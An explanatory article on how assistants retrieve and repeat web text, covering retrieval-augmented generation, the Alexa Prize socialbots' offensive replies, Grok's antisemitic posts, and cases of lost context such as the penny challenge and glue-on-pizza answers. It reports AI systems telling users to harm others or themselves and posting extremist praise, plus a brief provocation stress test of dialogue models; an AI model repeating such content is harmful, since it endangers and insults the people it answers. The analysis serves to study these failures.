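# Responsibility for harmful content when conversational systems retrieve and repeat web text

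## How assistants find web text and put it into answers

Assistants are computer systems that answer people in conversation. They include voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its ordinary search results. Many search the web before they answer, then give the user either a passage they found or a new text written from several passages. According to Google's June 2026 post *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, more than 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews, and more than one billion use AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

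People usually write web text for other readers in another setting, and repeating it in an assistant's answer can go badly wrong. An Alexa chat program repeated a Reddit user's line about killing foster parents to a customer, and Alexa turned a news site's warning about the "penny challenge" into a suggestion for a child. Several parties contribute to an answer like that, and deciding which of them should be held responsible requires some knowledge of how the assistant gets from the question to the reply.

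### From question to answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the ordinary question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" as an example.

The system first rewrites the user's question. In Google's AI features, a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before) produces several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. A question about weeds might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. It may also use stored information about the user, so a question about nearby restaurants from a vegan in San Francisco can lead to a search for vegan restaurants in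 San Francisco. The search engine therefore often receives words the user didn't write, and the user may not know what was searched for.

Some assistants don't search every time. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes how the company's Claude model first determines from the prompt whether to search. If so, the system runs the search and returns the results, sometimes several times, and the model then writes a final answer with cited sources.

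The search runs over an index, a store of text that the search provider prepared beforehand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical system, which converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text and then cuts that text into chunks. The cuts should fall at natural breaks, such as the ends of sentences or sections, and neighbouring chunks overlap a little so that less context is lost. Chunks can be quite small. The textbook chapter *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of 100 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) split the English Wikipedia into paragraphs, which produced 20,464,398 separate documents.

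Assistants commonly retrieve passages rather than whole pages. Some models can now take in millions of tokens at once, but systems still split pages into chunks, partly because cost rises with the length of the input (*ChunkRank*, 2026). A heading that reads "Never put these on your lawn" can therefore end up in one chunk and most of the list below it in the next.

The system then ranks the chunks by how well they match the query and keeps the best few. A second, slower model may reorder these candidates, and the system may also remove duplicates or prefer recent pages. The remaining chunks are the retrieved text, which the system puts into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a very simple prompt template. It opens with the instruction "Based on the following context, answer the question",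 continues with the top five chunks, and ends with the question.

Engineers call this whole method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An and colleagues write it as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

r = G(i + D + q)

Here q is the user's question and D is the set of retrieved documents, which in the experiments were five Wikipedia paragraphs. The instruction i tells the model what to do with them, for example to answer from these documents only. The plus signs mean that a template joins the three pieces into one text. G is the language model, which takes that text as input, and r is the response. Without retrieval the formula becomes r = G(i′ + q), with a different instruction i′, and anything in the answer that isn't in the prompt has to come from what the model learned in training.

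G receives everything as one run of text, so a paragraph by a turf scientist and a joke by a teenager arrive in the same form. Some systems attach the source, web address and date to each passage, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends, but the simple template above has no place for them. Whether the model has any information about where a passage came from depends on how someone built the prompt.

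### Selecting text and writing it

There are other, older ways to use web text than RAG. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, describe the first Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built socialbots, systems for open-ended chat. Many of the socialbots gave retrieval-based responses. They searched a stock of existing dialogue for a line that fitted what the user had just said, matching on shared word sequences, names or numerical measures of similarity, and repeated that line largely unchanged.

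Google still gives retrieval-based responses in its featured snippets, which are boxes at the top of the search results that show a short excerpt from a website. For the weeds question, the box might show two sentences copied word for word from a gardening site.

With RAG, the model writes new sentences. Each word depends on the retrieved passages, the question and the words already written, but the model does not have to copy the passages. In a retrieval-based response, someone outside the company usually wrote every word, and any mistake lies in choosing those words for this user. A RAG answer can be wrong in that way too, but it can also combine the name of one weedkiller from the first passage with the dose of another from the third, and so recommend a mixture that neither passage contains. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) acknowledges that AI Mode may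 "misinterpret web content or miss context".

The two methods overlap. A model can reproduce a passage nearly verbatim, and some early socialbots combined retrieval with generation. PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) reported in May that Google's AI answers now also give more weight to first-hand perspectives from public discussions. This brings other people's remarks and the model's own prose closer together on the same screen.

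### What the ranking measures

Everything in D is there because it scored well, so it matters what the score is a score of. In the classic method, which Jurafsky and Martin work through in detail, the system turns the query and each document into a list of numbers, one for each word. A number is larger if the word occurs often in that document and rarely in the rest of the collection. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

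score(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top of the fraction adds up the products of matching entries, and the bottom corrects for length. A document that shares no words with the query scores 0. In the chapter's toy example, for the query "sweet love", the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" scores 0.747, while "Sweet sorrow" scores 0.0779 because it lacks "love". The method rests on what Jurafsky and Martin call a "simplifying assumption" that documents with words similar to the query's are more relevant to the user.

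Newer systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text as a whole, which can match "weeds" with "dandelions". *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the system still retrieves the chunks closest to the query. This calculation does not measure whether the text is true.

Suppose a gardening forum has a thread titled "How to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and the first reply is "Petrol and a match. Works every time." The thread is short, and its opening words repeat the query almost exactly. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested embedding-based retrievers on documents that differed in one such feature at a time. The retrievers favoured short documents, literal matches, repeated names and information near the beginning, whether or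 not the document contained the answer. When the researchers gave a language model the documents that the retrievers preferred, it could perform 34% worse than with no documents at all. The tests were designed to expose weaknesses, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often a live search engine goes wrong. Commercial systems add signals of quality to the ranking because similarity alone isn't enough.

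A better measure of relevance wouldn't close the gap either, because a document can be relevant without being accurate. *Coverage, Not Averages*, a 2026 work on evaluating search systems, counts a document as relevant if its information would satisfy the need behind the query, and its instructions for judging relevance warn against confusing it with quality. In the health misinformation tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, human assessors judged relevance, correctness and credibility separately, and found some documents that were relevant and credible but wrong. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025), which reused these collections, found at least one helpful and one harmful document for 27 of 35 health topics. The harmful ones are difficult for an assistant to handle because they fit the question and look trustworthy.

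A relevant passage is not necessarily safe. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (2025) found that retrievers correctly select the passage that answers the query for many malicious queries.

### Four kinds of harm

The petrol reply is dangerous advice that could injure a user who followed it. The same thread might also contain a remark that anyone who lets a lawn get into that state is too stupid to own a house. An assistant that read this remark aloud would insult or distress the user without saying anything false about lawns.

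Further down, somebody might accuse a local gardener, by name, of stealing from customers. If the accusation is false and the assistant repeats it, the answer defames the gardener, who took no part in the conversation and may never hear of it.

The remaining kind of harm starts with a harmful request, meaning a question whose full answer would help someone do serious harm. For example, a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog with weedkiller, and the assistant explains. The answer might draw on a reliable veterinary page that tells owners what to keep away from their pets. Accuracy makes the harm worse in this case, whereas it would have protected the user who wanted to get rid of the weeds.

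Evidence about one of these harms isn't enough to judge the others. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models and counted unsafe answers. This is a good way to study harmful requests, but it provides very little evidence about people who ask honest questions and get bad advice. The offensive speech categories that Ram and colleagues drew up for the Alexa Prize cover profanity, insults, hate speech, and sexual, racially offensive and violent responses. A filter for rude words would let the petrol reply through because the reply contains none. Google's policies for featured snippets also list dangerous, harassing, hateful and medical content separately, and add a rule about unsupported accusations of serious malevolent acts. So when a company or a researcher reports that an assistant has become safer, it helps to know which of these harms they measured.

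### Who controls what

The author of a page writes the words that end up in D, but has little control over which words an assistant picks or what appears next to them. The website's owner has more control. Google's *Featured snippets and your website* explains how to block snippets for a whole page or for marked stretches of text. A page must be eligible for a snippet to appear in Google's AI features, so blocking snippets for the whole page also keeps it out of those features.

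Owners can now withdraw a site from those features altogether. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator required Google to give publishers "effective tools" for this, as Fortune reported. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* that Google had released a control to site owners worldwide by 1 September. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, similar content from other sites can still appear, and the setting doesn't affect model training. Only site owners can use the setting, so the person who posted the petrol joke on somebody else's forum can at most delete the post.

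The search provider builds the index and ranking that determine which passages are available as D. The model developer trains G, which affects how the model handles a joke, an insult or a request it ought to refuse. The operator is the company that offers the assistant to the public, whether or not it built the model. It writes the instruction i and decides what the user sees. It may also have some control over sources. According to Anthropic's documentation, companies that build on Claude can limit its web searches to chosen domains, block others, and cap the number of searches.

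These roles often overlap. Google runs the index, makes the model and operates AI Overviews. But ChatGPT sometimes relies on outside search providers, and a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model is an operator but not a developer. "The AI company" can therefore refer to any of two or three firms, which have different ways to prevent the same bad answer.

The last party is the user, who writes q and decides what to do with r. Google warns users that AI Overviews may contain inaccurate or offensive information and advises them to check anything important in more than one place. OpenAI tells them to open a cited source and check whether it supports the answer. This advice is sensible for someone reading on a screen, but harder to follow for someone who hears the answer from a speaker and has no link to open.

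The parties can reduce the risk at several points. Source filtering excludes or demotes sites, pages or passages before the assistant uses them. Attribution shows the user the source of an answer or of a statement within it. A generation-time check tests the question, the retrieved text or the draft answer before the user receives anything.

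## Offensive speech from web forums: the Alexa Prize socialbots

In September 2016, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams to build socialbots that could chat coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes about popular topics such as sport, politics and films. The teams tested their bots on the public. From 8 May 2017, Amazon customers who said "Alexa, let's chat" to their speakers reached one of the 15 bots at random.

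Customers first received a short message that they were about to try a beta version. The bot spoke in Alexa's voice and didn't reveal which team had built it. Customers could stop at any time and then rate the conversation from one to five. By November they had talked to the bots for more than 40,000 hours, according to Ram and colleagues, who ran the competition for Amazon.

### Where the bots got their lines

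A bot that is supposed to talk about anything needs a lot of material. Most teams programmed their bots to search the internet for it, as Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *'Kill your foster parents'*. The bots could take news from The Washington Post, facts from Wikipedia, or a popular social media post that seemed relevant to the user's last remark.

Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, and Twitter were attractive sources because their users reply to each other, so a program can split the threads into pairs of remark and response. Some teams also used Reddit to train their rankers, the programs that choose among several candidate replies. These teams counted whatever a Reddit user had said next in a thread as the correct response.

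Ram and colleagues warned that the tone and content of such material are often inappropriate for a bot, particularly when a single pair appears outside its thread.

### The foster parents case

In 2017 one of the bots told a customer, "Kill your foster parents." The customer wrote a harsh review on Amazon's website, calling the situation "a whole new level of ...". Dastin, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that an investigation found the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context. He doesn't print the post or name the forum, so the line may have been a joke, fiction or abuse. Reddit readers could check the rest of the thread to find out, but the customer heard only that sentence, in Alexa's usual voice.

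Amazon declined to discuss specific cases but told Reuters that such instances were "quite rare", given that millions of customers had used the socialbots. This may well be true, and Ram and colleagues also describe offensive replies as infrequent, but neither gives a count. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would mean ten offensive replies per million.

The organisers published an error rate of between 20.8% and 28.6% for the 2017 semifinals, but it combines incorrect, irrelevant and inappropriate replies, so it doesn't show how many were inappropriate. An off-topic answer counted the same as an abusive one.

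The team from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland had similar trouble that year. After the team trained its bot on Reddit comments, the bot's replies became nasty. The team added guardrails to keep it away from risky subjects, but it still recited the Wikipedia entry for masturbation to a customer. The text wasn't rude or false, but it was unsuitable for someone who had asked a speaker for a chat rather than looked up the word.

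### What counts as offensive

Some of these cases fit easily into the organisers' six classes of offensive speech from 2017, which range from profanity to violent responses. Ram and colleagues define violent responses as threats and inducements to violent acts, so that class includes "Kill your foster parents".

Other cases are harder to detect. Another bot described sexual intercourse with words such as "deeper", which is harmless in a sentence about lakes. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that catching it with machine learning was "almost impossible". The six classes cover this response because it is sexual, but they are defined for whole responses, and a program that looks for suspicious words would find none.

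In 2018 the organisers adopted a wider category, which they called sensitive content. In *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) include in it anything inappropriate that may offend people because of their gender, demographic group, culture or religion. They note that a remark can be acceptable in one culture and offensive in another, that sarcasm can hide an insult, and that recent events can make a topic sensitive. Their examples include "Jerusalem is the capital of Israel" and "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told".

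This definition is closer to what upsets people, but a filter can't easily apply it. The Santa Claus sentence is fine among adults but could upset a five-year-old. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that receives only the sentence has to give it the same label for both audiences, so it will either be too strict for adults or let the child hear it.

The makers of a bot called Eve partly addressed this problem by dividing their list of offensive words into three groups: blatantly offensive words, words that often occur alongside offensive language, and words that might offend a particular person. Eve would discuss words from the last group only if the user gave permission. This takes the listener into account, but asking permission to say something already reveals part of it.

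### Word lists and the first classifiers

A list of banned words is the simplest filter. Ram and colleagues found that a broad list had poor precision, meaning that many of the replies it flagged were not offensive, while a carefully chosen list had poor recall, meaning that it missed many offensive replies.

They also trained classifiers on short sequences of words from examples that people had labelled. These were their best results:

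| Class of response | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | over 97% | 90% |
| Racially offensive | 96% | 70% |
| Insulting | 93% | 40% |

The classifier missed six insults out of ten, even though its accuracy figures look reassuring. Accuracy counts every correct decision, including the easy ones about harmless replies. If 5 replies in 100 are insults, a classifier that catches two of them and makes no other mistakes is 97% accurate.

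The differences between the classes make sense, because swear words are recognisable on their own but an insult can be made entirely of polite words. Ram and colleagues give no figures for sexual responses, hate speech or violent responses, so there is no published estimate of how well the 2017 classifiers handled the class that includes the foster parents remark. They concluded that effective filters needed more research.

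### Learning from whole forums

A better classifier needs many more examples, and labelling millions of sentences by hand is expensive. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, found a way to collect examples from Reddit with very little labelling. Reddit consists of thousands of separate forums, called subreddits, and some are much cruder than others. The method works as follows:

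1. Start with a list of just over 800 offensive words. For each of more than 5,000 subreddits, divide the number of listed words by the total number of words. The highest score was 9.7%, or nearly one word in ten.
2. Keep the two ends of the ranking. The 144 subreddits that score above 1% count as sensitive, and the 2,802 that score below 0.2% count as non-sensitive. The subreddits in between drop out.
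3. Train a weak classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people have already labelled as toxic or not. This classifier gives any comment a probability of being sensitive.
4. Take 10 million comments from the sensitive subreddits: 7 million with a probability above 0.8, and 3 million that contain a listed word. Take another 10 million from the non-sensitive subreddits, all with a probability below 0.3 and no listed words.
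5. Train the final classifier, a neural network that reads each sentence in both directions, on these 20 million comments.

The idea is that people who swear a lot in a forum also say nasty things there without swearing. The word list identifies such forums, and the network can learn from offensive remarks that the list alone would miss.

Khatri and colleagues tested their two-stage classifier on 5,929 utterances from the chatbot competition, 1,517 of which people had labelled as sensitive. The classifier caught 92.0% of the sensitive utterances, while the word list alone caught 24.6%. The classifier's precision was 90.1%, compared with 99.4% for the list, so a larger share of the utterances it flagged were false alarms.

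The headline result was an F1 score of 95.5. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A precision of 90.1 and a recall of 92.0 give an F1 score of 91 for the sensitive utterances. The higher published score matches an average over both classes, weighted by size. The harmless utterances, which make up three quarters of the test set, raise that average. The result is still a large improvement over the word list, which scored 63 on the same test.

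A bigger problem is that the test provides better evidence about rude users than about the longer remarks a bot might copy from a forum. The sample utterances in the paper include "tell me something dirty" and "you're stupid", which are things people say to a bot. Half of the test utterances had four words or fewer, whereas the median Reddit comment in the training data had 11.

The classifier flagged the Santa Claus sentence, which the word list and the other models missed. But none of the models caught "You've done so well for someone with your education level." Each word is friendly, and a listener has to know how people talk to one another to notice the insult.

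### When the filter is too strict

Filters can also flag harmless text. Khatri and colleagues noticed that adding a word such as "devil" to a filter's word list produced false alarms, while leaving it out let offensive sentences through.

The University of Southern California's team had this problem in the fourth competition. Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021) report in *Viola* that the offensive speech classifier in Amazon's toolkit flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" and "justin you". They replaced it with Detoxify, a ready-made classifier that was more accurate on their own test set.

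Their bot, Viola, ran this check on both sides of the conversation. It discarded its own candidate replies if they scored too high, and answered high-scoring user remarks with a stock sentence about its discomfort. A false alarm on a candidate reply does little harm because the bot has others to choose from, but one on a user's remark means that the bot reprimands someone for something like boasting about a video game.

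Amazon had seen the same fault. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company still used a list of blocked words alongside a network trained on Reddit and Wikipedia comments, and that the system was too sensitive to the listed words. This is a little surprising, since the list had raised almost no false alarms in the 2018 test. Most chat is harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms, and live conversations presumably contained many more innocent uses of these words than the test did.

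Bots could also depend less on filters by relying heavily on prepared conversation, as the University of Texas at Dallas's entry did. *CASPR* (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the bot moved through a set of topics and used databases such as IMDb for films. For topics without a good database, the team wrote the lines by hand. A conversation about travel to Italy had five prepared stages, with several versions of each line.

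Basu and colleagues were reluctant to rely entirely on neural networks, partly because the networks' output is hard to control. A prepared line, such as one about gelato, will be insulting only if a team member writes it that way. This approach reduces the risk by limiting what the bot can talk about, since someone has to prepare every topic. When a user said something unrelated, CASPR had to pass the remark to other response generators.

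### Teams filtered, Amazon monitored

The student teams chose their sources and built the bots. Amazon encouraged them to clean their data and use broad filters when selecting replies, and gave them its own list of offensive words. If a user brought up a subject such as sex, the bot was supposed to suggest another topic.

Before the public launch, Amazon's employees tried the bots, and the teams received report cards that covered profanity and controversial remarks. After the launch, Amazon monitored the conversations. According to Ram and colleagues, when the system detected a profane or offensive reply, Amazon switched the bot off and notified the team. The team could switch it on again after fixing the problem, but had to wait at least six hours.

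This arrangement gives a team a good reason to fix its bot, since an offline bot collects no ratings. But it doesn't help the customer who has just heard the offensive reply, which only the team's own filter could have stopped.

The two checks were also less independent than they look. Amazon's monitoring initially used a word list, and the list Amazon gave the teams came from its own profanity detector. An insult made of ordinary words could get past both the team's filter and Amazon's monitoring, and the bot would then stay online until a person complained or read the transcript.

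Amazon seems to have accepted some of this risk deliberately. One of Dastin's sources said the company was willing to risk public blunders to test the technology in real life. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, occasionally ordered staff to shut down a bot, according to three people. Rohit Prasad, the head scientist for Alexa, said in 2018, "We are mostly reacting at this stage".

### The later competitions

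Reddit remained a source in the third competition, which ran from 2019 to 2020 and generated more than 240,000 hours of conversation. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* that the teams relied heavily on outside sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and that Amazon continued to supply its model for detecting sensitive content.

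In the fourth competition, Viola collected Reddit posts every day, filtered out profanity and put the headlines into ready-made sentences. When a user mentioned a trip to Japan and China, the bot repeated a headline about Japan and attributed it to "my bot friend". The invented friend makes the conversation livelier than a citation would, but the user has no way of knowing that the information came from Reddit.

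Amazon also began to replace its classifier in 2021. Hu and colleagues took RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text, and trained it further on the labelled Wikipedia comments. They then ran it on old socialbot conversations, found utterances that people considered offensive but the model had missed, and trained it again using these mistakes. The F-measure for offensive utterances rose by 6% on the Wikipedia test, and they describe the improvement on socialbot data as significant.

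The fifth and last competition took place in 2023, when large language models wrote many of the replies. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) describes a pre-release certification process that tested whether each bot could filter its replies and handle sensitive topics. The teams were still responsible for the filtering. Amazon's new classifier combined RoBERTa with a keyword-based classifier, so keywords were still in use six years after the first competition.

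The team from the Czech Technical University tested how bots respond to provocation. It had a language model play a badly behaved user and fed its messages to several dialogue models, including DialoGPT and BlenderBot. Safety classifiers flagged between 10% and 20% of the replies as potentially unsafe. About a third of these were false alarms, so roughly 7% to 13% of all replies were correctly flagged. The results are of little use for judging ordinary conversations, since most users don't behave like this. In response, the team added a rule-based check to the automatic classifier, which significantly improved its results.

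Cho and colleagues mention that DialoGPT's developers trained it on Reddit threads. Such a model can imitate the way forum users talk and produce an insult that nobody posted. An investigation like the one in the foster parents case would then find no original post.

The Technical University of Madrid's team argued that users feel ignored when a bot changes the subject as soon as they say something controversial. Its bot distinguished between neutral, controversial and sexual remarks, and between remarks aimed at the bot and at others. It let users express their opinions without giving any of its own. In conversations where this feature was used, or would have been if available, the average rating was 3.33 with it and 2.95 without it. The ratings measure how much users enjoyed the conversation, so they don't show that the replies were safer.

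### Grok and the posts on X

In July 2025, other people's posts influenced Grok, a much more prominent chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users publicly on the social network X, and on 8 July it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler.

xAI apologised on 12 July and published an explanation. According to the company's statement, an update had brought outdated code into use for 16 hours, and this code made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including posts with extremist views. The instructions involved told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

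In the formula r = G(i + D + q), the posts on X supplied material for the prompt, and the instruction i was to imitate their tone. The Alexa bot repeated one hostile line from Reddit, whereas Grok wrote new ones, so a filter that only detected copied posts would have missed Grok's.

The work was also divided differently. In the Alexa Prize, students built the bots and Amazon put them in front of customers, whereas xAI developed the model, wrote its instructions, ran the service and owned X. In its statement, xAI blamed the update and said that the underlying language model was not involved. That explains what changed on the day, but it is the company's account of its own failure. A model that praises Hitler because a few lines of instruction tell it to match the tone of a conversation still has a weakness after those lines are removed.

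## How accurate text becomes harmful when its context is lost

The Reddit line about foster parents reached an Amazon customer without the surrounding thread, which alone could have shown what its author meant. Lost context, or decontextualization, is the removal of surrounding words or circumstances that a reader needs to understand a passage correctly. It can happen even when the passage is quoted word for word.

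Suppose a gardening page contains the sentence "Salt kills weeds, but it also ruins the soil, so never put it on a lawn." An assistant that answers only "Salt kills weeds" repeats the page accurately but leaves out the warning. If the page had recommended salting the lawn, the source itself would be false, and quoting more of it would spread more bad advice. If the assistant changed "never" to "always", it would misquote the page. If no page mentioned salt, the model would have invented the advice.

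These faults need different remedies. Choosing better websites helps avoid false sources, and comparing the answer with the page exposes misquotations and many invented claims. Neither check would catch "Salt kills weeds" quoted without its context, because the page is reliable and the words are on it.

### The penny challenge

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl was stuck indoors in bad weather and doing physical challenges from a teacher's YouTube video, such as rolling over with a shoe on her foot. She wanted another, so she asked the family's Echo speaker for one, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*.

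Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted a screenshot of the reply, which The Verge's *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal 'challenge'* (2021) reproduces in full. Alexa began with "Here's something I found on the web" and named the site, ourcommunitynow.com. It then told the girl to plug a phone charger about halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs.

The site belongs to a Colorado organisation, Our Community Now. XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results told a child to play* dates the article to January 2020 and describes it as a news item about a TikTok stunt. The passage, which both Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* and Her.ie (2021) reproduce, had three sentences in this order:

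1. The challenge "is simple": plug the charger halfway in, then touch a penny to the prongs.
2. The sparks are supposed to be cool enough to win "instant internet fame".
3. "(Obviously, do NOT attempt this!)"

Alexa read out only the first sentence. The organisation later complained that Alexa had pulled the description "without proper context", according to The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge*. The organisation's article had also called the challenge "stupid" and "disturbing", so a reader of the whole page would have seen several signs of disapproval.

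The girl's question also changed what the sentence meant. In the article, it described something foolish that other people were doing, but as a reply to a child who had asked for a challenge, it became an instruction.

Following the instruction could have caused an electric shock or a fire. A British fire station manager had warned in 2020 that people could lose fingers, hands or arms this way. Livdahl, who was in the room, shouted "No, Alexa, no!", and she said her daughter was too smart to try it anyway. Alexa had named its source, a local news site, but a child couldn't have known from the name what the article's next two sentences said.

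It isn't clear why Alexa picked this article. Her.ie suggests that it matched the word "challenge", which is plausible. According to TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt*, Alexa passes most such requests to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so Microsoft's system may have chosen the page and Amazon's the sentence.

Amazon said it had taken "swift action" to fix the error. When The Verge asked Alexa for a challenge on 28 December, it got nothing similar, and asking for a challenge from the web produced either no response or one from a very small pool. That protects the next child who asks the same question, but it doesn't show that Amazon had changed how Alexa extracted sentences from web pages.

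### Missing negations and verdicts

Two months earlier, a Google user had searched for "had a seizure now what". The featured snippet advised holding the person down, putting something in their mouth, giving mouth-to-mouth breathing, and offering food. The web page it drew on had listed all of these as things not to do. The Verge confirmed the result at the time, and by late December the search no longer produced a snippet.

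*First Aid for Seizures*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains that holding someone down during a seizure can injure either person, putting an object in their mouth can damage their teeth or jaw, and giving them food or water can cause choking.

The snippet still contained part of the original warning. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation* prints the text, which advises putting something in the person's mouth and notes in brackets that this could cause tooth or jaw injuries. Someone kneeling next to a person in convulsions may be less likely than a calm reader to notice how odd this is.

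PhoneArena's version of the web page has "DO NOT" in front of every item. If the page had that layout, Google's system cut words out of the middle of sentences, which is closer to misquotation. Many web pages instead put a single "Do not" above a plain list, and a system that copies the list without its heading reproduces every item exactly while reversing the advice. The CDC avoids this by beginning each item with "Don't", so an item copied alone still includes the warning.

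Fact-checking articles are similarly vulnerable because they have to state a false claim to reject it. In October 2024 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact learned from a reader that Alexa was repeating such claims. When asked whether the recent Northern Lights were natural, Alexa had said that a research facility in Alaska generated them, and it cited Full Fact's website.

Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes further tests. Alexa said that the US Food and Drug Administration had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists, and credited this to the Australian Associated Press, which had published an article showing the claim was wrong. Alexa repeated the claim but left out the article's verdict. Naming the source made the error worse because it gave the claim the authority of the fact-checker that had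 rejected it.

Amazon acknowledged that these answers were "pulled out of context from their sources", and said Alexa had given them a very small number of times. Many of Full Fact's other questions produced no error, and Alexa sometimes cited the fact checks accurately. The tests therefore show that the fault was real and had more than one victim, but not how common it was.

### Jokes that arrive as advice

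In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, users began to share absurd answers. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the summaries suggested eating one to three rocks a day, and traced the idea to The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. Another answer told users to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to hold the cheese in place (Fortune, 2024). That tip came from a Reddit comment about ten years old, according to 9to5Google.

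Neither text was accurate in the way the penny article was, but a satirist who writes about the benefits of rocks isn't trying to deceive anyone. Readers know what The Onion is, so its writers don't need to say that they are joking. The answer left out the fact that the text came from a satirical publication, and even careful copying would not have preserved that fact because it wasn't stated in the text.

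Google explained in *AI Overviews: About last week* that hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat and that few web pages discussed the question seriously, a situation that search engineers call a data void. A geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that copy. The joke had lost much of its context before Google's system found it. An article about eating rocks looks more like expert advice on a geology company's site than in The Onion.

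According to the post, many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. The rocks and glue answers were real, by the post's own admission.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including limiting the use of satire and humour, restricting user-written content in answers where it could mislead, and improving its detection of nonsensical questions. It also reported finding content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers material such as harmful or obscene content, so it doesn't measure how often jokes were misunderstood, since most of those cases are merely silly.

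9to5Google later reported that AI Overviews was again suggesting glue on pizza, this time using articles about the original blunder as sources. An article that mocks advice has to repeat it, and a filter for satire wouldn't exclude ordinary news reports.

### Figures without their conditions

Medical figures often apply only to certain people. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported on an investigation in which the newspaper ran health searches and showed the answers from AI Overviews to charities and medical experts.

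When asked for the normal range for liver blood tests, Google's AI summary gave "masses of numbers, little context", in the Guardian's words as quoted by Gizmodo, and did not account for nationality, sex or ethnicity. If the upper limit were 40 for men and 30 for women (invented numbers), a woman with a result of 35 who saw only "normal: up to 40" would conclude that she was well. Experts feared that seriously ill people would skip follow-up care for this reason, according to eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash*. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust also objected that the summaries put the numbers in bold, which makes their limitations easier to miss.

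According to Search Engine Journal, Google replied that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful, and that many of the Guardian's examples came from incomplete screenshots. The objection about the screenshots is also about missing context, and it would be a good answer to the criticism of the liver results if the missing part of a screenshot had explained whom the ranges applied to.

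Gregory (2026) reported on 12 January, in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, that Google had removed some of the summaries. The company wouldn't discuss individual removals, but said it acts when summaries lack context. Slightly reworded versions of the liver questions could still bring up an AI Overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. As with the penny challenge, the fix applied to particular questions, but patients can ask the same thing in many ways.

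The investigation's other prominent example may not involve lost context. An AI Overview displayed advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect". It may have come from a web page about a different group of patients, or the model may have produced it by mistake, and only a comparison with the source page could settle which.

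The missing condition can also be a tool or a date. Gizmodo found that someone who asked Google whether to remove a tick with their teeth received the CDC's advice to pull upward with "steady, even pressure", which was meant for tweezers. When Full Fact asked Alexa whether Apple planned to remove the messaging app Telegram from iPhones, Alexa replied that Apple had removed it from its app store. Alexa may have taken this from a 2018 article that was correct when it appeared.

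A general warning to see a doctor doesn't make up for a missing qualification, and such warnings are rare. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found none in 89.4% of AI Overviews and 92.8% of featured snippets about baby care and pregnancy. These figures don't show how many of the source pages contained a warning, so they don't measure how often Google's systems drop one.

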